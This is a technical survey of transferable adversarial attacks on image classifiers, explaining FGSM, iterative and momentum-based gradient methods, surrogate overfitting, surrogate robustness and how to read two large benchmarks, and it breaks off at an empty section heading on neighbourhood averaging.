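# Gradient modification and feature destruction in transferable adversarial attacks

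## Adversarial examples that transfer between models

An adversarial example is an image changed slightly so that a classifier mislabels it. The change can be small enough that a person still sees a dog while the classifier labels the image as a piece of furniture. Some of these images also fool classifiers that weren't used to make them, including ones with quite different architectures. Researchers call this transferability, and Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) collected more than a hundred published attacks that exploit it in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*. This report covers two families of methods for increasing transferability. One changes how the attack computes its gradient, which determines the direction in which to change each pixel. The other tries to destroy features inside the network. Both are motivated by the suspicion that ordinary attacks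 rely too heavily on quirks of the one model used to create them.

The surrogate is the model the attacker uses to make the adversarial example, with access to its architecture and weights. The target, which some papers call the "victim model", is a second model that the attacker has never seen and wants the finished image to fool. An attack is white-box if the attacker has the weights of the model under attack, and black-box if it works without them. Most kinds of black-box attack send the target many trial images and learn from its scores or labels, but a transfer attack sends none.

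An untargeted attack succeeds if the target model gives any wrong label. A targeted attack is much harder because the model must give a specific wrong label that the attacker chose beforehand. *Revisiting Transferable Adversarial Images* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) explains that many changes to an image, even random ones, can push it out of its correct class, but few push it into a specific other class. In tests by Wang and colleagues, one method that attacks internal features fooled VGG-16 on 94.1% of images when any wrong label counted, but on only 4.2% when the model had to give the chosen label, even though the targeted version ran for 300 steps instead of 10. Nearly all the work on gradient modification and feature destruction reports untargeted results.

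The attacker also has a perturbation budget, ε, which is the largest change allowed to any pixel. Pixel values run from 0 to 255, and the usual budget is 16, about 6% of the range. People may still notice a change within this budget. Zhao and colleagues compared 23 transfer attacks under the same ε and found almost all of them more visible than a plain iterated attack.

The transfer success rate is the share of adversarial examples that a target model misclassifies. For N images with correct labels $y_i$ and a target model $f$,

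$$\text{success rate} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left[f(x_i^{adv}) \neq y_i\right],$$

where the bracket counts 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. Not everyone divides by the same number. Gu, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples Across Deep Neural Networks*, define a "fooling rate" that counts only the examples that already fool the surrogate. For an attack that beats its surrogate 99% of the time the two definitions nearly coincide. For one that beats it half the time they can be far apart.

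An attack's success rate includes the mistakes that the target model makes on clean, unaltered images, so it can be misleading without the model's clean accuracy. One of the defended models that Zhao and colleagues tested classifies 77.8% of the clean images correctly, which would give a success rate of 22.2% with no attack. The plain iterated attack scored 22.1% on this model, about the same as no attack.

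### One step along the gradient

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) introduced the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), the simplest attack that uses a surrogate's weights. It uses a loss function $L(f(x), y)$, which is small when the classifier $f$ gives the correct label $y$ a high probability and large when it does not. Training adjusts the weights to lower this loss. FGSM keeps the weights fixed and changes the image $x$ to raise it.

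The gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, $g = \nabla_x L(f(x), y)$, holds one number for every pixel value. Each number is the rate at which the loss changes as that value increases, so brightening the pixel raises the loss if the number is positive, and darkening it does if the number is negative. One backward pass computes all of these numbers, using the same backpropagation as training.

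For a small change δ, the loss behaves roughly like a straight line:

$$L(f(x+\delta), y) \approx L(f(x), y) + \sum_i g_i\,\delta_i.$$

The attacker wants the sum to be as large as possible, with no $\delta_i$ beyond ε in either direction. Since the budget applies to each pixel separately, the attacker can solve for each pixel separately. The best choice is to spend the full allowance in whichever direction raises the loss, which is $\delta_i = \varepsilon \cdot \operatorname{sign}(g_i)$. The sign function returns +1 for a positive number, −1 for a negative one and 0 for zero. This gives the attack:

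$$x^{adv} = \operatorname{Clip}\left(x + \varepsilon \cdot \operatorname{sign}(\nabla_x L(f(x), y))\right),$$

where the clipping step puts back any value that has left the range from 0 to 255.

The predicted rise in the loss is ε times the sum of the absolute gradients. A 224 by 224 pixel image with three colour channels has 150,528 values, so gradients that are individually negligible can together change the label. Goodfellow and his co-authors argued that networks are vulnerable to adversarial examples in general because they behave too much like linear functions of a very long input.

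FGSM works better than the linearity assumption used to explain it. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested that assumption by tracing where a network's output changes slope along a line through the input. The original image and its FGSM counterpart lay on different linear pieces, and the slope changed more often along the FGSM direction than along a random one. The slope at the original image is therefore a poor guide to the network's output 16 units away.

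### Many small steps

The obvious repair is to take a short step, measure the gradient again, and repeat. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, proposed this as the "basic iterative method". The transfer literature mostly calls it I-FGSM. Starting from $x_0 = x$, each step computes

$$x_{t+1} = \operatorname{Clip}_{x,\varepsilon}\left(x_t + \alpha \cdot \operatorname{sign}(\nabla_{x_t} L(f(x_t), y))\right)$$

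with a step size α smaller than ε. The clipping now has two jobs. It keeps every value between 0 and 255, and it keeps every value within ε of the original image, wherever the earlier steps have taken it. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) writes both limits in one line, for a pixel with original value $x$ and proposed value $x'$:

$$\min\{255,\; x+\varepsilon,\; \max\{0,\; x-\varepsilon,\; x'\}\}.$$

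The step size determines how much the second limit constrains the attack. Kurakin and his co-authors changed each pixel by 1 per step and took 20 steps for ε = 16, so the steps could add up to 20, and clipping would hold the change at 16. Many later papers set the step size to α = ε/T for T steps. With ten steps of 1.6, the total change can't exceed 16, so the ε limit has no effect, and a pixel reaches it only if its gradient keeps the same sign at every step. If the sign differs at even one step, the pixel ends at most 12.8 units from its original value.

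A made-up image of three grey pixels shows the arithmetic, with ε = 16 and α = 1.6.

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original value | 120 | 250 | 60 |
| Gradient of the loss | +0.002 | +0.0005 | −0.030 |
| Sign of the gradient | +1 | +1 | −1 |
| FGSM, before clipping | 136 | 266 | 44 |
| FGSM, after clipping | 136 | 255 | 44 |
| I-FGSM, after the first step | 121.6 | 251.6 | 58.4 |

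Pixel 2 can rise by only 5 units before it reaches white. The linear estimate of the gain in loss is therefore 0.002 × 16 + 0.0005 × 5 + 0.030 × 16, or about 0.51, of which pixel 3 contributes 0.48. Pixel 1 moves as far as pixel 3, although its gradient is one-fifteenth as large. A step proportional to the gradient, scaled so that pixel 3 moved by 16, would shift pixel 1 by about 1 and leave most of its allowed change unused.

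I-FGSM would now recompute the gradient at (121.6, 251.6, 58.4). If the new gradient for pixel 1 were negative, the second step would return that pixel to 120. The fractional values are inconvenient in practice because ordinary image files store whole numbers. Wang and colleagues recommend saving adversarial examples as image files before testing them.

Iterating makes the attack much more successful against the surrogate itself. In the same benchmark, FGSM fools its surrogate on 49.2% of images and I-FGSM on 99.6%.

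### Inside the network, and four places to change the attack

The surrogate, which both attacks treat as a single function, is a stack of layers. Each layer computes an array of numbers, called activations, from the previous layer's output. An intermediate layer's array for a given image is called a feature map. In a convolutional neural network (CNN), such as ResNet-50 or VGG-16, a layer slides many small filters across its input, and each filter produces a grid showing where in the image it responded and how strongly. Early layers respond to edges and textures, and later ones to object parts. A vision transformer (ViT) cuts the image into square patches, turns each patch into a vector, and updates each vector with information from all the others through an operation called attention. In both kinds of model, the last layer produces one score per class. The attack's gradient must pass back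 through all of these layers to reach the pixels.

One formula from Gu and colleagues, slightly rewritten, shows where there is room to intervene. The attacker looks for the perturbation

$$\delta^* = \arg\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \; \mathbb{E}_T\left[\,L(f_s(T(x+\delta)), y)\,\right],$$

where $f_s$ is the surrogate, $T$ is a transformation of the image, possibly a random one, and $\mathbb{E}_T$ is the average over such transformations. Plain I-FGSM leaves the image untransformed, uses the ordinary classification loss and takes the surrogate as it comes. An attacker who wants better transfer can change any of the following:

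- **The gradient.** The formula does not fix how the attacker searches for the maximum. Instead of following the latest gradient, the attack can combine it with gradients from earlier steps (momentum) or from nearby images.
- **The input.** The attack can compute its gradient on resized, shifted or otherwise altered copies of the image, which is input augmentation.
- **The loss.** The attack can measure damage to a feature map instead of damage to the final class scores. Feature-destroying attacks do this.
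- **The surrogate.** The attacker can retrain the model, replace some of its components, or alter the rules by which gradients pass back through its layers.

Some methods fall outside this scheme, such as those that train a separate network to generate perturbations. The boundaries between its categories are also not firm. Wang and colleagues class variance tuning, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image, as a gradient method, while Zhao and colleagues class it as input augmentation. Both reviews group changes to backpropagation with changes to the surrogate. A backpropagation change that affects only the gradient, leaving the weights, image and loss as they were, is equally a form of gradient modification, and "backward-pass modification" is the more exact name for it.

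### Two benchmarks and how to read them

Researchers who propose an attack usually choose which rival attacks to compare it with and which settings to use. Two large evaluations that run many attacks under the same rules are a better guide.

The first is by Wang and colleagues, from February 2026. They use 1,000 images compatible with ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled photographs, and make every adversarial example on ResNet-50 unless they state otherwise. They then test each example on twelve other systems. Three are CNNs (VGG-16, MobileNet-v2 and Inception-v3), four are transformers or close relatives (ViT, PiT, Visformer and Swin), and five are defences. The defences include an adversarially trained model, which learned from adversarial images, and three that try to clean the image before classifying it. The budget is 16, or 16/255 on a scale from 0 to 1, and untargeted attacks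 take 10 steps of 1.6/255. Attacks that change the input, the loss or the surrogate run on top of momentum by default, so their scores include any effect of momentum.

Zhao and colleagues test 23 attacks and 11 defences on 5,000 ImageNet images that all four of their CNNs classify correctly. Their main results use ResNet-50 as the surrogate and a perturbation budget of 16/255. The numbers come from the September 2025 revision, which appeared as a journal article in 2026; the first version had circulated since October 2023. Attacks that stabilise the gradient run for 10 steps, because more steps can lower their transfer, and the other iterative attacks run for 50 so that they have time to converge. Input augmentation attacks use five copies of the image per step. Zhao and colleagues also reduce each attack to its core technique, so that it is easier to tell what that technique contributes.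 In five repeated runs with 1,000 images each, 16 of the attacks gave identical results every time, and the other seven had standard deviations of at most 1.3 percentage points.

Rankings within either benchmark are more reliable than the absolute success rates. MI-FGSM, which is I-FGSM with momentum, fools Inception-v3 on 55.8% of images in the evaluation by Zhao and colleagues but on 37.4% in the one by Wang and colleagues, even though both use the same surrogate architecture, perturbation budget and number of steps. The gap may be partly due to image size (Inception-v3 receives images 299 pixels a side in Zhao and colleagues' evaluation and 224 in Wang and colleagues') and to the choice of pretrained weights. Whatever the cause, comparing one attack's score from one benchmark with another attack's score from the other would be a mistake.

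The averages that Wang and colleagues print need a correction as well. They run over thirteen columns, and one of those columns is the surrogate. For MI-FGSM the printed average is 38.3%. That includes 99.9% on ResNet-50, a white-box result that says nothing about transfer. The other twelve entries add up to 397.7, which makes an average of about 33.1%. (For the attacks that Wang and colleagues make on ViT, the column to leave out is ViT's.)

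Excluding the surrogate lowers the score most for attacks that do very well on the surrogate and badly on other models. FGSM falls from 30.3% to 28.7%, while I-FGSM falls from 27.7% to 21.7%. The iterated attack therefore trails the single-step attack by 7 points instead of 2.6.

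## What it means for an attack to overfit its surrogate

I-FGSM fools the surrogate much more often than one-step FGSM does, but it fools most other models less often. The usual explanation is that I-FGSM overfits the surrogate. The term comes from machine learning, where a model overfits when it fits details of its training data that new data do not share. *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (2017) argued for this explanation from an early experiment that ran I-FGSM on Inception-v3 with 1 to 10 steps. As the number of steps increased, the success rate on unseen models gradually fell.

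### The analogy with training

Training a classifier means choosing weights θ that make the loss small on n labelled images, in the hope that it will also be small on new images. An attack chooses a perturbation δ that makes the loss large on m surrogates, in the hope that it will also be large on new models:

$$\min_\theta \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L(f_\theta(x_i), y_i) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} L(f_j(x+\delta), y).$$

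The image's pixels correspond to a classifier's weights, the surrogate to its training data, and the unseen models to its test data. Zhao and colleagues use the same analogy to explain why techniques that help classifiers generalise, such as data augmentation, also help attacks transfer.

Usually m is 1, so the attack adjusts 150,528 pixel values to fit a single "sample". Even so, in the evaluation by Zhao and colleagues, the plain iterated attack fools VGG-19 on 72.7% of the images after 50 steps on ResNet-50. A classifier trained on one photograph, by contrast, would be useless on the next. Two differences probably explain why the attack transfers better than the analogy suggests. First, image classifiers are far from independent samples, because researchers train them on the same photographs with similar methods. Second, the budget limits how far the attack can move each pixel, however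 long it runs, while ordinary training puts no such hard limit on the weights.

The analogy does correctly predict that more surrogates help. *Use as Many Surrogates as You Want* (2025) cites an earlier theoretical result that attacking more models lowers an upper bound on the generalisation error. In its experiments, transfer improved with more models at each step and with more distinct models over the whole run. But models of the same kind seem to be partly redundant. *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability* (2025) attacks a pool of ordinary and adversarially trained models, including both convolutional models and "metaformers", a family that includes transformers. Removing half the models of one kind did not significantly change its success rates.

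An attack's overfitting to its surrogate is also different from the surrogate's overfitting to its own training images, and preventing the latter does not necessarily improve transfer. *Why Does Little Robustness Help?* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2023) found that strong data augmentation gave surrogates the smallest gap between training and test performance and the worst transfer. In its CIFAR-10 tests, which used small images in ten classes, examples made on an ordinary ResNet-18 with a budget of 8 fooled VGG-16 on 71.4% of images. When the ResNet-18 had trained with heavy CutMix, which pastes patches of one training image into another, the rate was 15.7%.

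### Three meanings of the word

People use "overfitting" for at least three things an attack might do, and evidence for one is not always evidence for the others.

In its loosest sense, overfitting means a **success gap**, where the attack fools the surrogate much more often than it fools the target. In the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, I-FGSM's success rate drops from 99.6% on ResNet-50, the surrogate, to 36.5% on VGG-16, a gap of 63 percentage points. FGSM has a negative gap, since its success rate rises from 49.2% on ResNet-50 to 54.6% on VGG-16. FGSM is weak even on its own surrogate, so the negative gap isn't evidence that its perturbations are especially general. The gap also depends on how hard the target is to fool. The same I-FGSM images fool ViT only 7.5% of the time, which widens the gap by 29 points to 92 even though the attack hasn't changed.

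**Falling transfer** is a stricter meaning, and closer to what "overfitting" means in training. The attack keeps raising the surrogate's loss, but additional steps make it worse at fooling the target. Detecting this requires measuring transfer at several step counts. An attack can have a large success gap and still improve on the target with every step, in which case stopping early would reduce transfer.

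The third meaning is a **model-specific direction**: the attack moves the pixels in a way that raises the surrogate's loss and does little to the loss of other models. One can check this without counting any fooled images, by comparing the gradients of the two models. Suppose an attack takes a short step of length r along the surrogate's gradient. To a first approximation, the target's loss rises by

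$$r \cdot \|\nabla_x L_{target}\|_2 \cdot \cos\varphi,$$

where φ is the angle between the two gradients. A step along the target's own gradient would gain the same amount without the cosine, so the cosine is the share of the possible gain that survives the transfer. Zhang and colleagues measured an average of 0.141 between an ordinary ResNet-18 and an ordinary VGG-16 on CIFAR-10. That is an angle of about 82 degrees, which is nearly perpendicular. But a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, and two random directions in that many dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02 in size. The two models share much more than chance would give them, and it is enough: with a budget of 16, ordinary ResNet-18 examples fooled VGG-16 on 90.6% of images. Most of the direction can be specific to one model and the attack can still transfer very well.

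### Transfer against the number of steps

Based on curves of this kind, Zhao and colleagues ran momentum attacks for 10 steps and other iterative attacks for 50. The momentum attacks converged within 10 steps and could get worse after that, while the others had not converged by then.

A ten-step comparison makes momentum attacks look better than they are, because they are near their peak by then while most other attacks are still improving. It also hides the later decline. Running every attack for 50 steps would have the opposite bias. Zhao and colleagues recommend publishing the whole curve of transfer success over steps, which seems the only fair solution when attacks peak at different points.

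The evidence on plain I-FGSM is more mixed than the 2017 experiment suggests. *LGV* (2022) reports that on a single ordinary network, I-FGSM transferred best at around 50 steps for all eight targets. The LGV method trains the network for ten more epochs and uses the weights saved along the way as surrogates. With these surrogates, 50 steps were still about right for targets in the ResNet family, but transfer to two Inception models was already falling by then. A surrogate that improves transfer can therefore also make it peak after fewer steps, at least for some targets.

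Other results are also mixed. *Improving the Transferability of Adversarial Examples with New Iteration Framework* (2021) found that going from 10 steps to 50 raised success on undefended models by 6.9% on average, across different step sizes. On defended models, the success rate of an attack combining momentum with random resizing and shifting rose and then fell as steps increased. *Training Meta-Surrogate Model for Transferable Adversarial Attack* (2021) trained a surrogate specifically to produce transferable examples, and success rates on CIFAR-10 clearly increased with more attack steps. More steps therefore sometimes reduce transfer, depending on the surrogate, the target, the use of momentum and probably the step size.

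The step size deserves more scrutiny than it usually gets, because it could explain some of I-FGSM's disadvantage against FGSM without any overfitting. With ten steps of 1.6, I-FGSM uses the full budget of 16 only on pixels whose gradient never changes sign, whereas FGSM uses it on nearly every pixel. If the sign were random at each step, a pixel would end up, on average, only about 3.9 units from where it started. Real gradients are presumably more consistent, but I-FGSM will still tend to make the smaller perturbation.

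### Smoothness and gradient similarity

Zhang and colleagues explain differences in transfer with two properties, which they define precisely enough to measure.

The first is how smooth the surrogate is. The Hessian of the loss, $\nabla_x^2 L$, is the matrix of its second derivatives with respect to the pixels, and it describes how the gradient changes as the image changes. Its dominant eigenvalue, written $\lambda_{\max}$ here, measures the strongest curvature around the image. Zhang and colleagues average this over the data:

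$$\sigma_f = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\lambda_{\max}\left(\nabla_x^2 L(f(x), y)\right)\right].$$

A smaller σ means a smoother model. On a smooth surrogate, the gradient at the original image remains a good guide some distance away. (This is a property of the model. Some attacks instead look for a flat region of an unchanged model's loss, which is a different way to get a similar benefit.)

Gradient similarity is the cosine from the previous pages, averaged over images. For a surrogate f and a target g,

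$$S(f,g) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\frac{\nabla_x L(f(x),y)\cdot\nabla_x L(g(x),y)}{\|\nabla_x L(f(x),y)\|_2\,\|\nabla_x L(g(x),y)\|_2}\right].$$

Gradient similarity measures how well the two models' gradients align at the original image, and smoothness affects how long that alignment stays useful as the attack moves away from it. If this is right, smoothness should matter more at larger budgets, as it did on CIFAR-10. With VGG-16 as the target, the correlation between smoothness and transfer success rose from 0.61 at a budget of 4 to 0.77 at a budget of 16, while the correlation for gradient similarity fell from 0.92 to 0.82. The pattern was weaker on ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, where similarity remained the better predictor throughout.

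Across eight targets and three budgets, the two properties together accounted for between 69% and 92% of the variance in transfer success. The attack's success rate on the surrogate barely predicted transfer, with correlations between −0.16 and 0.20. This is partly because Zhang and colleagues used a strong attack that nearly always fools its surrogate. Still, white-box success is almost useless for predicting transfer in the usual setting.

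There is also a theorem. Zhang and colleagues reworked an earlier lower bound on the probability that an example fools both models, and its simplified form is

$$\Pr(\text{transfer}) \ge C - k\sqrt{1-\underline{S}},$$

where $\underline{S}$ is the lowest gradient similarity over the data, and C and k are positive. The bound improves if the surrogate is smoother or more accurate. It is helpful as a list of things that could matter, but hardly as a prediction. Under their own approximations k is about 1.4, and C can't be more than 1 because the left-hand side is a probability. Even with the average similarity of 0.141 in place of the lowest, the bound subtracts about 1.3. It then promises only that the probability of transfer exceeds some negative number.

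The accuracy term is questionable in practice too. Zhao and colleagues tested a ResNet-50 surrogate with its internal settings tuned for transfer. It classified only 34.9% of clean images correctly, but its adversarial examples fooled DenseNet-121 99.5% of the time.

### Undertrained and slightly robust surrogates

If smoothness and similarity drive transfer, changing the surrogate while keeping the attack the same should change how well the attack transfers. There are two well-studied ways to do this.

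One way to reduce overfitting is to stop training the surrogate early. In *Query-Free Adversarial Transfer via Undertrained Surrogates*, Miller and Vosoughi (2020) trained CIFAR-10 models for 90 epochs, saved them along the way, and made adversarial examples on every other saved version. With I-FGSM and a perturbation budget of about 13, examples from a fully trained ResNet-18 reduced GoogLeNet's accuracy to 35.4%, while those from the best intermediate version reduced it to 5.6%. Miller and Vosoughi chose that version after seeing the results, which would normally be a concern, but the best epoch was nearly the same for every target.

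Gradient similarity explains only part of this. It jumped after epoch 30, when transfer also improved, but in many cases it did not fall much when transfer later got worse. Curvature, which was lowest around the best epoch and rose afterwards, helps explain the later decline. The exception was MobileNet-v2, whose curvature had no such low point and which benefited least from undertraining. On ImageNet, undertraining it brought essentially no benefit, while undertraining each of the other four architectures helped against every target. A regression on similarity and curvature, with a separate constant for each surrogate architecture, accounted for 68% of the variance in the targets' accuracy after the attack.

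Miller and Vosoughi also compared I-FGSM with its momentum version at each epoch. Momentum's advantage grew with the surrogate's curvature (average correlation 0.86). On ResNet-18, the smoothest of the five surrogates, plain I-FGSM did about as well as momentum at the best epoch. This is some of the better evidence that plain iteration is weak because of the shape of the surrogate's loss, but it is a correlation, and many other things about a network change during training.

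The other way is to give the surrogate a little adversarial training. Zhang and colleagues found that transfer first rises and then falls as the training budget grows. Curvature drops steeply at small training budgets and then levels off, while gradient similarity keeps declining. A little training therefore makes the surrogate much smoother with a small loss of similarity, but further training reduces similarity with almost no gain in smoothness. On ImageNette, with an attack budget of 16, switching from an ordinary ResNet-50 surrogate to an adversarially trained one raised success on VGG-16 from 61.7% to 96.5%. But on CIFAR-10, with a budget of 4, using an adversarially trained surrogate lowered success on DenseNet-121 from 70.7% to 65.3%.

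Zhang and colleagues suggest that similarity declines because adversarial training changes the distribution of images the model learns from, and that models trained on different distributions have less similar gradients. Data augmentation tests this because it changes the training distribution in other ways, and all four kinds they tried lowered similarity on CIFAR-10. Label smoothing, which replaces each hard label with a slightly uncertain one, is the most informative because it also made the surrogates smoother. They still transferred worse than ordinary ones, so smoothness alone is not enough for good transfer.

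Their best surrogates combined two training methods. Sharpness-aware minimisation, which looks for weights whose neighbours also have a low loss, improved gradient similarity. Jacobian regularisation, which penalises outputs that change quickly with the input, improved smoothness. Using both raised the attack success rate on VGG-16 from 71.4% to 96.6% on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation budget of 8.

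A slightly robust surrogate seems to help targeted attacks as well. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2024) used a ResNet-50 with a very small amount of adversarial training and got better targeted transfer in most cases.

In the largest recent comparison, *Defense That Attacks* (December 2025), Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa adversarially trained 36 architectures with a training budget of 2. They then made adversarial examples on four small architectures and tested them on eight larger ones, using both the ordinary and the robust version of each. The attack had a budget of 16 and combined momentum with gradients averaged along a path from a black image to the real one. The figures are the targets' remaining accuracy, so lower numbers mean better transfer.

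| Surrogate | Robust targets | Ordinary targets |
|---|---|---|
| Robust | 13.16% | 26.58% |
| Ordinary | 48.09% | 32.88% |

Robust surrogates have an advantage of about 6 points against ordinary targets and about 35 points against robust targets. Comparing the columns takes more care because the 36 robust models classify only 50% to 72% of clean images correctly, so some of the errors in the robust column would occur without any attack.

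Awad and colleagues attribute the result to robust models relying on more meaningful features, such as the head and legs of an ostrich instead of the texture of its feathers. They base this on maps of which pixels influenced the models' decisions. They did not measure curvature or gradient similarity, so their results fit the explanation by Zhang and colleagues but do not directly test it.

The benchmark by Zhao and colleagues shows the other side of the trade-off with two variants of an attack that uses an adversarially trained ResNet-50 as the surrogate. One fools VGG-19 on 96.7% of images but an adversarially trained target on only 24.8%, hardly more than the 22.2% of clean images that this target misclassifies. The other fools the same robust target on 62.0% of images but VGG-19 on only 68.7%, a lower rate than the plain attack achieves with an ordinary ResNet-50 as the surrogate. The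 best amount of robustness for a surrogate may therefore depend on the target.

### Does overfitting explain low transfer?

Overfitting can't explain poor transfer if it only means a gap between success on the surrogate and success on the target. Saying that I-FGSM transfers badly because it does much better on the surrogate than on the target states the same fact twice. A fall in transfer success is a more interesting observation, but it also needs explaining. An explanation needs a quantity that can be measured separately from the success rate and whose changes affect the success rate.

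Curvature and gradient similarity predict which surrogates work well, and training methods that improve both also improve transfer. But they describe the models only at the original images. FGSM and I-FGSM on the same ResNet-50 start with the same curvature and similarity, yet FGSM fools VGG-16 on 54.6% of images and I-FGSM on 36.5%, so the difference must arise during the attack.

The way to find out is to follow the target's loss along the attack's path. For small steps, the total change in the target's loss is roughly

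$$L_{target}(x_T) - L_{target}(x_0) \approx \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \nabla_x L_{target}(x_t)\cdot(x_{t+1}-x_t).$$

A researcher with access to several held-out models can record each term of this sum, along with the surrogate's loss and the average size of the perturbation. If the later terms are close to zero, the attack is raising only the surrogate's loss, and transfer levels off without falling. The target's loss falls only if later terms are negative, which means the attack is undoing something that worked. This can happen, for example, because the budget limits each pixel to 16 units of change. If the surrogate's gradient changes sign, the attack may reverse a change that was hurting every model in order to gain a little more on the surrogate, which would count as overfitting.

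It would also help to include a second, separately trained copy of the surrogate. Examples that fail on the copy too depend on the surrogate's particular weights, while examples that work on the copy but fail on other architectures depend on the surrogate's architecture. Miller and Vosoughi's results suggest that both can happen. On CIFAR-10, I-FGSM examples from a fully trained ResNet-18 left another ResNet-18 with 22.4% accuracy and DenseNet-121 with 21.6%, so sharing an architecture made no real difference. On ImageNet, with momentum, examples from a fully trained MobileNet-v2 reduced another MobileNet-v2 to 4.6% accuracy but left the other architectures with between 20.9% and 34.3%.

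A separate test, which takes little compute, can check the effect of the unused budget. It pushes every changed pixel in the finished I-FGSM images further in the same direction, until it has moved the full 16 units, and then evaluates the images again. If success on VGG-16 rises from 36.5% to near FGSM's 54.6%, then much of what people have called overfitting in that comparison was just a smaller perturbation.

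## Averaging gradients over steps and nearby images

I-FGSM bases each step on a single gradient, computed at a single image. If the gradient's sign at some pixel is peculiar to the surrogate at exactly that image, the step changes the pixel's value in the wrong direction, and the next step may well reverse the change. One family of attacks uses an average of gradients instead. Older attacks in this family average over the steps already taken, and newer ones also average over images close to the current one.

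### Momentum

MI-FGSM, the attack that *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* introduced, keeps a running total $g$ of past gradients and steps along the sign of the total:

$$g_{t+1} = \mu\, g_t + \frac{\nabla_x L(x_t)}{\|\nabla_x L(x_t)\|_1}, \qquad x_{t+1} = \operatorname{Clip}_{x,\varepsilon}\left(x_t + \alpha \cdot \operatorname{sign}(g_{t+1})\right).$$

Here $L(x_t)$ is short for $L(f(x_t), y)$, and $g_0 = 0$. The decay factor μ determines how quickly old gradients fade. The usual value is 1, so old gradients don't fade and $g$ is a plain sum.

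The denominator is the sum of the gradient's absolute values, so every step adds a vector of the same total size. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* explains that the attack accumulates directions instead of raw values, which keeps the updates from oscillating strongly. Without the division, the later steps would probably outweigh the earlier ones, because the loss is nearly flat and the gradient tiny when the classifier's confidence in the correct label is very high, and the gradient grows as the attack lowers that confidence.

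A made-up two-pixel image shows the effect of the sum, with μ = 1 and a step size of 1.6. The absolute values of the gradient's entries add up to 1 at both steps, so dividing by their total changes nothing.

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient at step 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Gradient at step 2 | 0.6 | −0.4 |
| Running sum after step 2 | 1.1 | 0.1 |
| Total change with I-FGSM | +3.2 | 0 |
| Total change with MI-FGSM | +3.2 | +3.2 |

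I-FGSM moves pixel 2 up and then back down. MI-FGSM keeps moving it up because the first gradient still slightly outweighs the second. If μ were below 0.8, the sum for pixel 2 would be negative and the pixel would move back down. Even with the current μ, if the third gradient is (0.6, −0.4) again, the sum falls to −0.3 and the pixel reverses. Momentum only delays a reversal until gradients in the new direction outweigh the earlier ones.

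According to *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, momentum should help because it stabilises the direction of the updates and carries the attack past poor local maxima, small peaks in the surrogate's loss where a greedy attack would get stuck. *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* (2025) identifies MI-FGSM with "heavy-ball" momentum, a standard optimisation technique, and attributes the better transfer to a more stable sign.

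MI-FGSM should also produce larger perturbations than I-FGSM within the same ε, because pixels whose updates reverse direction leave part of their budget unused, and momentum makes reversals rarer. In the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, the average success rate is 27.7% for I-FGSM and 38.3% for MI-FGSM. Some of that gap may come from the perturbation's size rather than its direction, and success rates alone can't separate the two.

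### Looking ahead

If momentum is going to carry the image in a certain direction anyway, the attack could measure the gradient a little further along. Nesterov's accelerated gradient, another technique from optimisation, does this, and *Nesterov Accelerated Gradient and Scale Invariance for Adversarial Attacks* (2019) built it into an attack called NI-FGSM. The attack computes its gradient at a look-ahead point,

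$$\tilde{x}_t = x_t + \alpha\mu\, g_t,$$

and otherwise follows the rule for MI-FGSM. The step itself still starts from $x_t$.

Taken literally, this formula gives almost no look-ahead. After the first step, the absolute values in $g_t$ add up to 1, so they average about 0.0000066 across an image's 150,528 values. With α = 1.6, a typical pixel value moves by about 0.00001 on the scale from 0 to 255, which would make NI-FGSM practically the same attack as MI-FGSM. But in the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, NI-FGSM fools VGG-16 on 66.5% of images and MI-FGSM on 57.9%, a gap that such a tiny shift could hardly cause. The code presumably scales the gradient differently. For example, dividing by the mean absolute value instead of the sum would give a look-ahead of about 1.6 units after the first step, and more later as $g_t$ grows. This change would not affect MI-FGSM, because multiplying every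 term by the same constant leaves the sign of the sum unchanged.

The benefit of looking ahead depends on the target. NI-FGSM scores 15.4% against ViT, compared with 14.5% for MI-FGSM, and does slightly worse than MI-FGSM against DiffPure, a defence that cleans the image before classifying it. The average over all models rises only from 38.3% to 40.0%.

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Boosting Adversarial Transferability through Enhanced Momentum*, asked whether the accumulated total is the best direction for looking ahead, even if it is a good direction for stepping. They replaced it with the gradient from the previous step alone:

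$$\tilde{x}_t = x_t + \alpha\,\tilde{g}_{t-1}, \qquad \tilde{g}_t = \nabla_x L(\tilde{x}_t).$$

The attack then adds the new gradient $\tilde{g}_t$ to the running total as before. It already has $\tilde{g}_{t-1}$ from the last step, so the change requires no extra gradient computation. With Inception-v3 as the surrogate, the change raised success on Inception-v4 from 51.9% to 60.2%. On an adversarially trained Inception-v3, success rose only from 13.4% to 14.9%. Old gradients therefore seem more useful for choosing the update direction than for choosing where to compute the next gradient, at least on ordinary CNNs.

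This attack is called PI-FGSM, short for "pre-gradient guided momentum iterative FGSM", but the patch-wise iterative FGSM has the same abbreviation. The evaluation by Zhao and colleagues uses "PI" for the previous-gradient attack, while the PI-FGSM in the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, with an average of 44.7%, is the patch-wise one. The patch-wise attack takes enlarged steps that would push many pixels over the budget, and it uses a small kernel to pass each pixel's excess on to the surrounding pixels. It does not look ahead or use momentum.

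### Averaging over a neighbourhood

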